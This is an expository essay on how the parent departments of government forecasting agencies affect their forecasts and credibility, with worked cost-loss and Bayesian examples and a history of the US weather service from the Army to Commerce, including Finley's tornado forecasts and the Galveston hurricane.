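# How parent departments shaped government forecasting agencies, and what this implies for public AI evaluators

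## What a parent department controls, and how that can change a forecast

Governments run agencies that work out what is likely to happen. Weather services predict storms. Statistical offices estimate employment, prices and harvests, and often project them forward. Fiscal councils, which are public bodies independent of the finance ministry, make or check economic and budget forecasts. In the past few years, some governments have added agencies that test what AI models can do and what risks they pose. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally called the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026, both countries changed where their agency sits within government.

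Most government forecasting agencies belong to a parent department, which is the ministry or other body that funds the agency, appoints or oversees its head and answers for it politically. Armies, farm ministries, treasuries, science bodies and legislatures have all been parents. The choice of parent may affect the forecasts, or whether people believe them, which matters whenever a government sets up a new agency or moves an old one.

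A parent department includes more than its minister. The Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), a White House rule for 16 American statistical bodies, defines a "parent agency" as the department's head, every layer of management between that head and the statisticians, and the department-wide offices for functions such as law, personnel, budgets, computing and press. An agency with a sympathetic minister can therefore still wait months for help from the computing office.

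A parent department can affect an agency's mission, meaning what it forecasts and for whom. Governments settle much of this in the agency's mandate, the tasks that law or a minister assigns to it. The department can also affect the agency's credibility, meaning whether people believe its forecasts, and may help the mission while harming credibility, or the reverse. Staff at a crop-forecasting office inside a farm ministry soon learn which crops officials and farmers worry about, so their forecasts are more useful to both groups. But that closeness also gives a grain trader reason to wonder whether someone pressured the staff to change the harvest figure. *The Public Trust Rule Turns One* (Wogan 2025) reports that Katharine Abraham, who chairs the US Committee on National Statistics, said at a webinar that good rules should make figures accurate and objective, and should also make people see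 them that way.

Independence can also be divided into two kinds. Formal independence is protection written into law or charter, such as a fixed term for the head, a separate budget or the right to publish. Independence in practice is the freedom an agency actually has to choose its methods and publish its findings. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, kept its formal right to publish but lost most of the staff it needed to do so. In November 2024 NCES listed its protections under the new rule, including the power to decide the content and timing of its products without the department's review or approval. In March 2025 the government dismissed all but three of its roughly 100 staff. By July 2026 it had 12, according to *2026 Midyear Update*, a report on the health of federal statistics (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026).

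Forecast bias is a tendency to err in one direction on average. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on about one in five of the days given a 20% chance of rain. Verification is the systematic comparison of past forecasts with what happened. One common tool for it is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

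Forecasts can be poorly calibrated for technical reasons unrelated to politics. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) examines rainfall forecasts for the English county of Devon from 51 runs of a weather model. The share of runs with heavy rain was too high when used as the probability of heavy rain. A simple correction, fitted to the previous winter's record, calibrated the probabilities. Technical errors of this kind have to be ruled out before a bad forecast can be blamed on a parent department.

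### The levers

A department can weaken an agency through its budget without changing any of the agency's figures. According to Pierson and colleagues, eight of the 13 main US statistical agencies have lost at least 18% of their purchasing power since 2009. Most still publish on time, though sometimes with less detail for local areas or small groups. To keep such losses visible, the federal rule requires the parent department to present the agency's budget request separately, with its own figures and justification, and to let the agency's head take part in the budget talks.

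Statistical agencies have been starved of resources, but the evidence doesn't show that their figures have been corrupted. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) repeats its July 2025 finding that it had seen no meddling by the executive branch in underlying data or published estimates. The association also found delays, thinner reports and one likely instance of improper political influence.

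The power to appoint and dismiss an agency's head can affect its forecasts, because a head who could lose the job over an unwelcome number has a reason to consider how that number will be received. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of the Federal Statistical Agencies* (2025) includes a collection of press coverage of the dismissal of Commissioner McEntarfer of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Leaving an acting head in the post is a quieter method, since an acting head is presumably easier to replace than one with a fixed term. On July 1, 2026, only six of the 13 agencies had a permanent head.

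A parent department also influences which clients an agency serves. A weather office in a farm ministry will tend to focus on frost, while the same office in a transport ministry will tend to focus on fog at airports. This can happen without anyone suppressing anything. The American rule reasonably builds in a preference of this kind. Agencies *must* consult officials of the parent department about which products would be useful, but they consult Congress, the states and other users as the agency heads think appropriate. The administration's proposal to move the Bureau of Labor Statistics from the Department of Labor to the Department of Commerce would therefore change, among other things, which department's officials the bureau must consult.

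Clearance is the requirement that a superior approve a report before publication. A superior can use it without altering a figure, by holding a gloomy report until after a vote or striking out the paragraph that explains it. The Office of Management and Budget forbids parents to require clearance of the content of statistical products, which expressly include projections and forecasts, but its list of 16 protected bodies contains no weather service and no AI tester. Pre-release access is a milder power that lets ministers or officials see official figures before the public does, so a minister can prepare a story in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) notes that the parent's staff generally may not comment on the data before the official release.

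A parent department can give a forecaster data or withhold it. A forecaster inside a tax ministry may see this month's receipts, while one outside waits for publication. The parent may also want to see the data the agency holds. A business that suspects its survey answers will reach an inspector has good reason to answer guardedly or not at all. The American rule therefore gives the statistical agency sole authority over access to its confidential data and keeps that data apart from regulation and law enforcement. A parent can also restrict an agency's methods. In 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order limiting the techniques its two statistical agencies may use to protect the privacy of the people in their data.

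The last lever is control over staff careers, which affects even junior staff. Someone who depends on the parent for promotion, for permission to publish or for a job in the same city may soften a conclusion without being asked. Under the federal rule, an agency's head can let staff submit technical papers to journals without the parent's approval, which gives them professional standing of their own. Other changes have made staff more dependent on the parent. Pierson and colleagues report that statisticians in the budget office have been placed in a new employment category that makes them easier to fire. They also report that the National Agricultural Statistics Service has lost nearly 40% of its staff and is moving many jobs from Washington to St. Louis.

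Rules against misuse of these powers depend on somebody enforcing them. At the webinar that Wogan described, Nancy Potok, a former US chief statistician, asked what would happen next if a parent department did not comply and the chief statistician complained.

### When to warn

The choice of clients can change a forecaster's behaviour even when everyone involved is honest, and simple arithmetic is enough to see how. Suppose an agency must either warn of an event or stay silent, and it puts the probability of the event at p. A false alarm costs C, a missed event costs L, and correct calls cost nothing. A warning then costs (1 − p)C on average, because it is wrong with probability 1 − p. Silence costs pL on average. Warning is the cheaper course when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

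p > C/(C + L).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (C = 1, L = 9), the agency should warn whenever the probability of the event is above 10%. If the two are equally bad, it should warn only above 50%.

Suppose two agencies have the same data and model, and both put the probability of a flood at 20%. The first belongs to a civil defence ministry, which would be blamed for deaths in an unannounced flood, so it assigns a loss of 1 to a needless warning and 9 to a missed flood. Its expected loss is 0.8 if it warns and 1.8 if it stays silent, so it warns. The second belongs to a trade ministry that hears mostly from businesses angry about needless closures, and it assigns a loss of 1 to each error. Its expected loss is still 0.8 if it warns but only 0.2 if it stays silent, so it issues no warning. The agencies make different decisions even though neither has shaded its probability.

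This makes it hard to judge the agencies from outside. If the first agency warned only on days with a 20% risk of flooding, four out of five of its warnings would be false alarms. A critic who compared its warnings with actual floods would conclude that it was badly biased, though its probabilities might be perfectly calibrated.

The same applies to forecasts of a quantity. Suppose each pound of overestimated revenue harms a treasury nine times as much as each pound of underestimated revenue. The forecast that minimises expected harm is the figure that revenue has only a 10% chance of falling below. Revenue will exceed that forecast nine years in ten, and a statistician will find a large pessimistic bias, though nobody in the treasury will consider it a mistake.

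The formula depends on how C is defined. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) uses the definition common in weather research, where C is the cost of taking precautions, which the user pays after every warning, right or wrong. Acting costs C for certain and not acting costs pL on average, so the threshold is C/L. With costs of 1 and 9, that is about 11% instead of 10%. The two versions agree if L in the first formula is replaced by L − C, the extra loss from being unprepared. The difference between them is small when C/L is low and large when it is high.

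Economou and colleagues studied how the best warning changes when its issuer and recipient face different losses. They used two hypothetical tables of losses for the Devon rainfall, one for an ordinary user and one for a forecaster who minds embarrassment. A red warning followed by very little rain was a loss of 25 points for the user and 70 for the forecaster. They then computed the best warning for each at eight levels of predicted rain, using the same probabilities. A red warning was best for the user at the three highest levels but never best for the forecaster.

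The first-guess tool that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, used at the time produced warnings closer to the embarrassed forecaster's, with a single red warning in the whole winter of 2013–14. This evidence is only suggestive, because the loss tables are invented and human forecasters at the Met Office, not the tool, made the final decisions.

An agency that sets a high threshold for warnings may be protecting itself or its parent department, but it may also be responding to how the public treats false alarms. People who have sat through several may ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the standard calculation by letting compliance fall as false alarms rise, and found that the best threshold for users was then higher than the simple cost-loss ratio.

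The agency can avoid much of the problem by publishing the probability. The verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, recommends that each user then choose a threshold based on how much a false alarm or a missed event would harm them, using the forecaster's past performance as a check. But some uses still require a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to sound a siren, and ministers often want a yes-or-no answer.

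### What a reader does with a suspect figure

Credibility has its own arithmetic. Take a reader who expects economic growth of 2% next year but is quite unsure, with a variance of 4 around that guess. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so this means being off by about two points is normal.) An agency publishes a forecast of 4%. The reader knows that the agency's forecasts carry random error with a variance of 1. If the uncertainties follow the usual bell curve, the rational course is to move part of the way from the old guess towards the report, and the fraction is

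weight = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

Here that is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the reader ends up expecting growth of 3.6%.

Suppose next that the agency belongs to a finance ministry, and the reader suspects the ministry of tilting the figure but can't tell which way or by how much. The suspected tilt has a mean of zero and a variance of 3. The reader treats that uncertainty as extra noise, so the weight on the report drops to 4/(4 + 1 + 3) = 0.5. The same report now moves the reader's estimate only to 3%, and the variance left after reading it is 2, compared with 0.8 without the suspicion.

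A known and constant bias does not cause this damage. If everyone knows that the ministry adds exactly one point, they subtract it and the weight stays at 0.8. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) states that a predictable bias cannot deceive a rational reader. It adds that when readers expect a bias, a truthful report misleads them, because they correct for something that isn't there. An honest agency can therefore mislead its readers if they suspect its parent department of biasing the forecast.

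A forecast's slant is harder to correct for when readers don't know the motive behind it. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, summarises a well-known model by the accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia in which investors cannot see what a company's manager is trying to achieve, and so cannot fully remove the slant from the manager's earnings report. The same reasoning applies to a department that has several goals, some of them private.

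Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, describe this as a choice between well-informed sources and well-understood ones. In their example, one may learn more from a pollster with a familiar slant than from one with a larger sample and an unknown slant. The suspect agency above had an error variance of 1 and a bias variance of 3. A cruder forecaster with an error variance of 2 and a bias variance of 0.5 would get a weight of 4/6.5, or about 0.62, so a sensible reader would prefer it.

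In their model, every opinion a reader sees also reveals a little about the source's slant. Readers who know the subject well learn more from each opinion, so financial analysts should learn an agency's slant sooner than the public does. Readers keep returning to familiar sources and may never consult an unfamiliar one enough to learn its slant, unless it is much better informed. If that is right, moving an agency to a new parent has a drawback, because readers' knowledge of its old slant may no longer apply.

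The fixed weight of 0.8 or 0.5 is a simplification. It assumes that the suspected bias is unrelated to the truth, and it gives a surprising report the same weight as an expected one. Readers are often unsure how good a source is and judge it partly by what it reports. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), which builds on work by Gentzkow and Shapiro on media bias, finds that this produces a form of confirmation bias even in readers who follow the rules of probability exactly. They trust a source less when its figure is far from what they expected. An agency that readers already doubted because of its parent department would therefore lose the most credibility when its news was surprising.

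### Would reputation do the work anyway?

On a rival view, the parent department matters much less. Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, so a forecaster who skews them to please a minister builds up a bad record that colleagues, users and future employers can see. Forecasters care what those people think, often more than what the minister thinks, so they will resist pressure whichever department they work under.

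The theory of costly misreporting gives this some support. In the simplest case of Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the sender gains from raising readers' beliefs but faces a penalty that grows with the square of the report's distance from the truth. The inflation in the report then equals the weight readers give the report divided by the severity of the penalty. If the weight is 0.8, the inflation is 0.8 at a severity of 1 and 0.2 at a severity of 4. Damage to the sender's professional reputation can serve as such a penalty. When readers are unsure of the sender's motives, a more severe penalty also reduces the part of the inflation they cannot predict, so it can make the report more credible as well as more honest.

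How soon anyone can detect a bias depends on how fast the forecasting record builds up. Suppose an agency's forecasts are typically off by 1.5 points and somebody has added a bias of half a point. It would take about 36 independent forecasts to distinguish that bias from bad luck with ordinary statistical confidence. A daily temperature forecaster makes that many in a little over a month, but an annual budget forecaster needs 36 years, by which time the minister and the forecaster will have left and the department will probably no longer exist. For rare events, such as great floods or the worst things an AI model might do, there may never be a usable record.

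Concern for reputation can also make forecasts worse. In the Devon exercise, fear of looking foolish kept the forecaster from ever issuing a red warning. Professional pride protects against the errors that critics notice, and critics of a false alarm may be louder or quieter than the people a missed event would harm. The effect of reputation also depends on who hands out the rewards. A good name among statisticians elsewhere helps a forecaster less if their next job is in the parent department.

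Still, some experienced practitioners support the view. Potok told the same webinar that the most effective oversight she had seen came from data users and other stakeholders with a direct line to members of Congress. An agency's reputation with such people matters because they can take their complaints to Congress. The direct test of the view is to compare the forecast errors of ministries with those of independent bodies.

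No single kind of evidence settles how parent departments affect forecasts. The history of an agency that changed parents can show who gave which order and what the staff did next. But governments move agencies in response to events such as a war, a scandal or a new technology, and those events can change the forecasts by themselves. Statistical comparisons can cover many agencies and don't rely on memoirs, but they include only published forecasts and usually reduce quality to one number. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre, explains why one number is not enough. The value of a forecast depends on both its hits and its false alarms, and users with different costs weigh them differently. Surveys and experiments are the only direct way to measure whether people believe a forecast, but they don't show whether the forecast deserves to be believed.

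## The US weather service under the Army, Agriculture and Commerce

The National Weather Service, which issues forecasts and storm warnings for the United States, has had three parent departments. It started in the Army in 1870, moved to the Department of Agriculture as the Weather Bureau in 1891, and moved to the Department of Commerce in 1940, where it took its present name in 1970. Many of the same people, instruments and telegraph lines moved with it in 1891, so comparing the service before and after that move can help show what a new parent added. But the science, technology, funding and leadership also kept changing, which makes the parent's effect hard to isolate.

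### Soldiers as weather observers

The Smithsonian Institution, a research body and museum in Washington, organized weather observations before the Army did. In 1848 it approved a plan to recruit volunteer observers, and it persuaded telegraph companies to carry their reports free. By 1860 about 500 stations were sending daily reports by telegraph, according to Grice's *The Beginning of the National Weather Service*.

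Shipping losses led to the push for official storm warnings. According to the Air Weather Association, storms on the Great Lakes in 1868 and 1869 sank more than 1,100 vessels and killed more than 500 people. Increase Lapham, a student of meteorology in Milwaukee, sent clippings about the wrecks to the city's congressman, Halbert Paine. Paine introduced a resolution requiring the Secretary of War to arrange weather observations at military stations and give notice of storms on the Great Lakes and the coasts. President Grant signed it on February 9, 1870.

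According to a National Weather Service history, the case for choosing the Army was that "military discipline would probably secure the greatest promptness, regularity, and accuracy" in the observations. This was sensible, because a forecaster in Washington needed simultaneous readings from many places to follow a storm, and a volunteer who missed a reading left a gap. The Army probably had its own reasons to want the work. Its budget fell from about $80 million in 1869 to $40 million in 1871. Colonel Albert Myer, who ran the Signal Service, the Army's communications branch, had to rebuild his corps in peacetime, and he backed Lapham's campaign.

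Myer's soldiers set up and expanded the weather service quickly. On November 1, 1870, nine months after the resolution, sergeants at 24 stations took readings at 7:35 in the morning and telegraphed them to Washington. By 1878 the service had 284 stations. Observers took eight sets of readings a day, three of them simultaneously across the country. Reports reached the press an average of an hour and forty minutes after the instruments were read.

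A civilian network with enough money might have done as well as the Army's. *History of Signal Service*, the service's own 1884 account, says no civilian corps ever had. It also says that soldiers' weather work cost the country little, since the Army had to keep them ready for active service anyway. Congress opened an inquiry into the service that same year, so its officers had reason to put their case strongly.

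Discipline had its limits because many observers worked alone. Grice tells of a Midwestern observer who lost heavily at poker and pawned his station's instruments. An inspector found him still taking regular readings in the pawnbroker's shop.

The Army turned to civilians for meteorological knowledge. Lapham issued the first storm warning on November 8, 1870, and Cleveland Abbe, a respected meteorologist, began public forecasts in 1871. They forecast simply by assuming that the weather in one place would move on to the next place downstream. Myer cared more about public service than research, and Abbe was the only permanent professor he employed.

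Under the Army, the weather service served farmers and merchants as well as military and maritime customers. In 1872 Congress extended the warnings to the whole country "for the benefit of commerce and agriculture." From 1873 thousands of rural post offices displayed the forecasts as "Farmers' Bulletins". In 1877 headquarters told observers to report any locusts and whether they flew with or against the wind. The service was therefore helping farmers nearly twenty years before it joined the Department of Agriculture. However, the Army also used the observers as soldiers when it needed them, to suppress labour riots and fight in its wars against Native Americans.

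### How the Army lost the weather

Myer died in 1880. The next year his successor, General William Hazen, learned that the service's disbursing officer, Captain Henry Howgate, had embezzled up to $237,000 with false vouchers. Critics pressed Hazen to cut the service's spending by the missing amount, and in 1884 reduced appropriations forced 18 stations to close. Howgate could have stolen from a civilian department just as easily.

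Hazen also wanted the Signal Service to do science. He added four senior and three junior professors and set up a "study room" for research. According to Mystic Seaport, he hoped the corps would rank among the foremost in theoretical meteorology. He wanted it to have the status of a separate corps, with the kind of freedom the Army Engineers had. His superiors worried that weather work had absorbed nearly the whole Signal Service and that the Army could not spare the men from it if war came. Both concerns were reasonable, because the Army needed signallers and studying the physics of storms required people with other training.

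Congress took up the quarrel through the Allison Commission, a joint committee that investigated four federal scientific agencies from 1884 to 1886. Kevles, in *Allison Commission*, writes that the weather service and two surveys were accused of doing research for abstract and not strictly practical purposes. Government scientists replied that all their work was practical. Several added that laymen could not judge research and that political functionaries should not administer it. Hilary Herbert, an Alabama congressman on the commission, wanted to move the weather service to a civilian department but also insisted on direct democratic control, which shows that supporting a civilian home for the service did not require supporting scientific independence.

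The majority preferred to leave things as they were, and Congress agreed. Guston (1994), in *Congressmen and scientists in the making of science policy*, finds that the inquiry nevertheless had more influence than historians had thought. Some of its recommendations became law through appropriations bills, where opponents overlooked them. Congress tightened its hold on the scientific bureaus by itemising their budgets and controlling promotions. An agency can therefore lose much of its independence in practice without changing parent departments.

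In January 1888 a blizzard on the Northern Plains killed more than a hundred children, among others, and in March another killed an estimated 400 people in the Northeast. The National Weather Service's *The Weather Bureau Begins* records that both arrived "without warning" and treats them as the point when the service's troubles became a crisis. A civilian parent department probably would not have done better with the same methods, but by then the service had few defenders. One of its inspectors told reporters that the man in charge of predictions was too much a scientist and too little a weather observer. General Adolphus Greely, who took over after Hazen's death in 1887, had concluded by 1889 that he could not reconcile the factions.

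The Army was also glad to be rid of the work. Jeremiah Rusk, a former governor of Wisconsin who became Secretary of Agriculture in 1889, saw the value of forecasts to farmers and asked for the weather service to be moved to his department. President Benjamin Harrison recommended the transfer that year, and Congress approved it in 1890.

### A bureau for farmers

The U.S. Congress' *An act to increase the efficiency and reduce the expenses* of the Signal Corps (1890) put the new Weather Bureau under the direction of the Secretary of Agriculture from July 1, 1891. Its list of duties kept storm warnings, river gauging and marine intelligence, and included frost signals, cold-wave signals and temperature and rainfall reports for "the cotton interests". The budget clause required the secretary to prepare the Bureau's future estimates. Shipping kept its warnings, but the clause provided that the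 service should be "specially developed and extended in the interests of agriculture."

The Act did much less to make the Bureau independent. The President appointed the chief with the Senate's consent, but the chief had no fixed term and no protected right to publish. Congress also allowed the President to put the Army's Chief Signal Officer in charge of the civilian bureau and to lend it up to four more officers. Soldiers already doing the work could transfer at the same pay if the Bureau needed them, and skilled observers had first claim on suitable jobs. President Harrison instead chose a civilian chief, Mark Harrington of the University of Michigan. Later chiefs stayed in office for long periods. The NOAA Central Library lists only four between 1895 and 1963.

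Farmers got more from the weather service after its transfer to the Department of Agriculture. According to the Library, there was new money for distributing forecasts and warnings in agricultural districts. The Bureau set up networks of volunteers to record daily temperatures and rainfall, building on state networks that the Signal Service had already supported. The entomologist Andrew Hopkins later used those records to work out the safest planting dates for avoiding insects, and by 1917 there was a seeding calendar for North Carolina in map form. In 1908 the Bureau began experimenting with general weekly forecasts to help farmers plan, and by 1910 it was issuing them regularly.

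Some of this would have happened under the Army too. But the new money and the budget clause fit what one would expect from a parent department with a particular clientele, and the effect shows up in the choice of products, not in their accuracy. Forecasters still worked mostly from surface readings and knew little about the upper air. In 1892 the Bureau tried to warn of thunderstorms by having each observer telegraph the next one along the storm's path, but this failed because the telegraph lines ran in the wrong directions.

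The move did not win over every farmer either. History Nebraska's *Timeline Tuesday* quotes H. F. McIntosh of the *Western Stockman and Cultivator*, a farm paper in Omaha, who criticised the government in 1892 for trying to forecast Nebraska's weather. McIntosh thought the task impossible, an objection that moving the service to a friendlier department could do little to address.

### Cuba and Galveston

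The worst failure of the Agriculture years involved Caribbean storm warnings and had little to do with agriculture. Congress created a storm-warning service for the region in 1898. According to a National Weather Service station list, its centre opened in Kingston, Jamaica, and moved to Havana the following February. The Belen Observatory in Havana already had long experience of hurricanes, and its warnings competed with the Bureau's.

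Willis Moore, the Bureau's chief from 1895 to 1913, responded by banning Cuban weather telegrams and stopping the Bureau's Havana office from sending storm reports directly to New Orleans, according to Erik Larson's 1999 book on the disaster, quoted in Econlib's *Lessons from Isaac's Storm*. On August 28, 1900, Moore wrote to the president of Western Union asking for help and complaining that independent observatories were issuing hurricane warnings "to the detriment of commerce and the embarrassment of the Government service." Moore was acting Secretary of Agriculture at the time, so there was nobody above him in the department to object.

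Less than two weeks later a hurricane struck Galveston, Texas, and killed at least 6,000 people. The Belen forecasters had recognised that the storm was moving into the Gulf of Mexico, according to Origins' *Galveston 1900*, but the Bureau had forecast a track up the Atlantic coast. Isaac Cline, the Bureau's man in Galveston, had earlier told residents that the island was immune to hurricanes.

Moore may not have been responsible for all of this. In Little's article for History.com, the hurricane scientist Kerry Emanuel blames Moore's jealousy of the Cubans for the loss of their data, but also points out that American hurricane science was not very advanced. A telegram from Havana might not have persuaded officials who believed that the storm was heading for New England. Others in the Bureau also held Cuban forecasting in contempt. According to HistoryNet, Colonel Henry Dunwoody, the Bureau's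 senior official in the Caribbean, thought that predicting a hurricane's course was "a matter of divination".

Dunwoody came from the old Signal Corps, where the Army had made all its general forecasts in Washington. This habit of central control outlasted the change of parent department. HistoryNet describes Moore as insisting that headquarters, not the local men, should determine what was going on locally. If anything, the Galveston case suggests that official forecasters in any department risk seeing a rival's correct warning as an embarrassment.

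Being wrong did not immediately damage the Bureau's reputation, at least in Chicago. Ten days after the storm, Cox (1900) reported in *Letter from H.J Cox to Miss Julia A. Lapham* that practically all the city's papers had praised the Bureau's work. Cox wrote on Bureau letterhead and may have interpreted the coverage generously. Still, readers in Chicago had no easy way to know what forecasters in Havana had seen, so they could not hold it against the Bureau.

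### Aviation and the move to Commerce

The Bureau had been working for pilots for twenty years by the time it left Agriculture. It began daily flying forecasts in 1919, mainly for the Post Office's air mail and for military aircraft. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made it responsible for weather services to civilian aviation and paid for a national network of stations to observe weather at the surface and in the upper air. Teletype machines began replacing the slow and unreliable telegraph in 1928, and their circuits covered more than 32,000 miles by the mid-1930s.

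President Franklin Roosevelt transferred the Bureau to Commerce on June 30, 1940. In his message, reprinted in the National Weather Service's history, he cited the Bureau's "major responsibility in the field of air transportation." He promised better coordination with the government's other aviation work "without in any way lessening the Bureau's contribution to agriculture."

Congress gave the Bureau its aviation mandate, and the money to carry it out, fourteen years before the move to Commerce, while the Bureau was still part of the Department of Agriculture. The Bureau changed departments because its mission had already changed. Nearly the reverse happened in 1891, when the move to Agriculture came with an instruction to expand the service's work for agriculture, though farmers had already been clients for years. Anyone who compared the Bureau's products in 1925 and 1945 and attributed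 the difference to Commerce would be crediting it with work done under Agriculture.

Improvements in accuracy are even harder to credit to a department. The radiosonde, a balloon-borne instrument that transmits readings from the upper air by radio, came into routine use in the late 1930s, and forecasts began to improve steadily. After World War II the military gave the Bureau 25 surplus radars. Computer models of the atmosphere followed in the 1950s and satellites in the 1960s. All of these would have helped a weather bureau under any department that paid for them.

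Farmers did eventually lose some help from the weather service. Until 1974, its employees acted as state climatologists around the country and published the volunteers' records. The service ended the programme that year to save money and left the states to make their own arrangements. It is unclear whether an agriculture secretary would have protected the programme. The service still supplies climate maps to the Department of Agriculture, its former parent.

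### Finley's tornadoes

Tornadoes offer a closer comparison, because for a few years two government services faced the same hazard with much the same science and behaved differently. The story starts in the Army in 1884, with a sergeant named John Finley. For three months Finley forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

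| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured success by the share of his forecasts that were correct, which was (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never looked at a weather map and forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%, which is better than Finley's score.

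But the measure was at fault. When an event is rare, the easy correct answers swamp the few that matter. Gilbert's remedy was to set aside the 2,680 uneventful cases and ask how many of the remaining 123, in which a tornado was forecast or occurred or both, were hits. That gives 28/123, or 0.23. He then subtracted the hits that luck alone would produce. A person who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8 hits, so the corrected score is

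(28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8) = 0.216.

Forecasting "no tornado" every time scores zero on Gilbert's measure. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure the same year: the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, minus the share of cases without a tornado in which he raised a false alarm. Finley scores 28/51 − 72/2,752, or about 0.52, and always forecasting "no tornado" again scores zero. The two scores differ because Gilbert penalised false alarms much more heavily, but both show skill. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts, against a base rate of under 2%.

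Whether the Army should have published the forecasts depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, as well as on skill. If C is the harm from a false alarm and L the harm from a miss, as in the warning-threshold formula, Finley's forecasts have a total harm of 72C + 23L, and never forecasting has a total of 51L. Finley does better when 28L exceeds 72C, or when a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. For a tornado, that condition seems easy to meet if a false alarm means an hour in the cellar. It is harder to meet if the forecast covers a district so large that nearly everyone who takes shelter does so unnecessarily.

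The record was unreliable. Finley warned that his roughly 800 reporting stations could not cover the districts properly and that reports were still incomplete. If nobody saw a tornado he had forecast, the correct forecast would look like a false alarm. His eight-hour forecasts may also have been improving, since 6 of 43 tornado forecasts were verified in March, 11 of 25 in April and 8 of 10 in May. But the numbers are small, and his 16-hour forecasts in May did badly, with 3 of 22 verified.

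The Army stopped the experiment from reaching the public. *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center* (Corfidi, 1999) dates the ban on the word "tornado" in forecasts to 1886, while the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* dates General Hazen's order to 1887. Officials were judging how the public would react more than they were judging Finley's maps, believing that the harm from a prediction "would eventually be greater than that which results from the tornado itself." In the formula, this puts the harm from a warning (C) above the harm from the tornado (L), so even a forecast with a 50% chance of being right would not justify a warning.

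### Fifty years without the word

The Weather Bureau inherited the ban from the Army and kept it for nearly its whole time in Agriculture. Forecasters could warn of "destructive" local storms, as they did on the morning of May 27, 1896, before a tornado killed people in St. Louis, but they could not use the word "tornado." In 1899 J. I. Widmeyer, director of the Bureau's Oklahoma section, complained that residents fled to their cellars at every thunderstorm. He claimed that the damp in the shelters had killed more people than all the tornadoes that had ever occurred.

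A better argument for the ban was that nobody yet knew enough about the upper air to forecast tornadoes for small areas. This argument weakened as airplanes and then radiosondes began to supply the missing observations, and the Bureau, still in Agriculture, lifted the ban in 1938. Francis Reichelderfer became its chief that year, though the timing doesn't prove that he was the cause. Lifting the ban changed little. Corfidi reports very few tornado forecasts in the 1940s, because the district offices thought the public did not understand them. The offices had some evidence for this, since rumours alone had brought a few communities close to panic.

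On March 20, 1948, a tornado struck Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma without warning and did more than $10 million of damage, much of it to parked aircraft. The commanding general, Fred Borum, told two of the base's weather officers, Major Ernest Fawbush and Captain Robert Miller, to find out whether such storms could be forecast. They relied partly on papers by Weather Bureau researchers. Five days later, the two officers thought the weather charts looked similar to those of March 20. Borum asked whether a tornado was likely, and when they said yes, he had them issue a forecast. Crews moved aircraft into hangars and tied down loose objects. At about six that evening, a second tornado hit the base, causing another $6 million of damage but no injuries.

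The forecast was partly luck, and the usual account of it may be too simple. In *The Tinker AFB Tornadoes of March 1948*, Maddox and Crisp redrew the weather charts for both days and found that conditions aloft had differed markedly, and were much more dangerous on March 25. They suggest that Borum's presence in the weather station and his new safety plan for the base did as much to prompt the forecast as any resemblance between the charts.

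This comparison does not favour one kind of parent department over another. The Army had silenced Finley, and the Air Force had been part of the Army until 1947. The difference was the client. Finley's forecasts were for the public, whose panic the Army feared. Fawbush and Miller were forecasting for a single commander, Borum, who had expensive aircraft standing in the open and a staff who would follow a drill. A false alarm would waste an afternoon, but a missed tornado could wreck his airfield again. The Bureau's district offices had access to similar science, but they had to warn whole states, where people had no drill to follow, and they expected to be blamed for scares.

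The comparison is imperfect because the two services were forecasting for areas of very different size. Borum was also an unusually determined customer, and a different general might have accepted that the first tornado was an act of God.

### The Bureau changes its mind

Success at Tinker made the Bureau's silence harder to defend. The Air Force put Fawbush and Miller in charge of tornado forecasts for much of the central United States, and many of these forecasts reached the Bureau and the public. On July 12, 1950, Reichelderfer (1950), in *Statements Concerning Tornado Forecasting*, told the Bureau's stations to stop saying that they could not or were not permitted to forecast tornadoes. "There is no regulation or order against the forecasting of tornadoes," he wrote. He also asked for "good probability of verification" before anyone issued such a forecast, a standard that Finley's tornado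 forecasts, 28% of which came true, would hardly have met.

The letter was at least as much about public relations as forecasting. Its opening complaint was that such statements "tend to reflect discredit on the Bureau", and the Bureau did not set up a tornado unit for almost two more years. A dispute over military warnings finally prompted it to act. Early in March 1952, after tornadoes in Alabama, Arkansas and Georgia, word got out that military bases had received warnings that the public had not. The Air Force responded by forbidding its staff to release forecasts to the public, but this drew more attention to them. Under pressure from Congress and the press, Reichelderfer created a civilian service that month.

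When the unit became permanent, the Bureau deliberately picked relatively inexperienced forecasters because it thought they would have fewer preconceptions about whether the job could be done. Managers evidently thought that decades of avoiding the job had shaped the older staff's views of it, and that neither the end of the ban nor the move to Commerce had changed those views.

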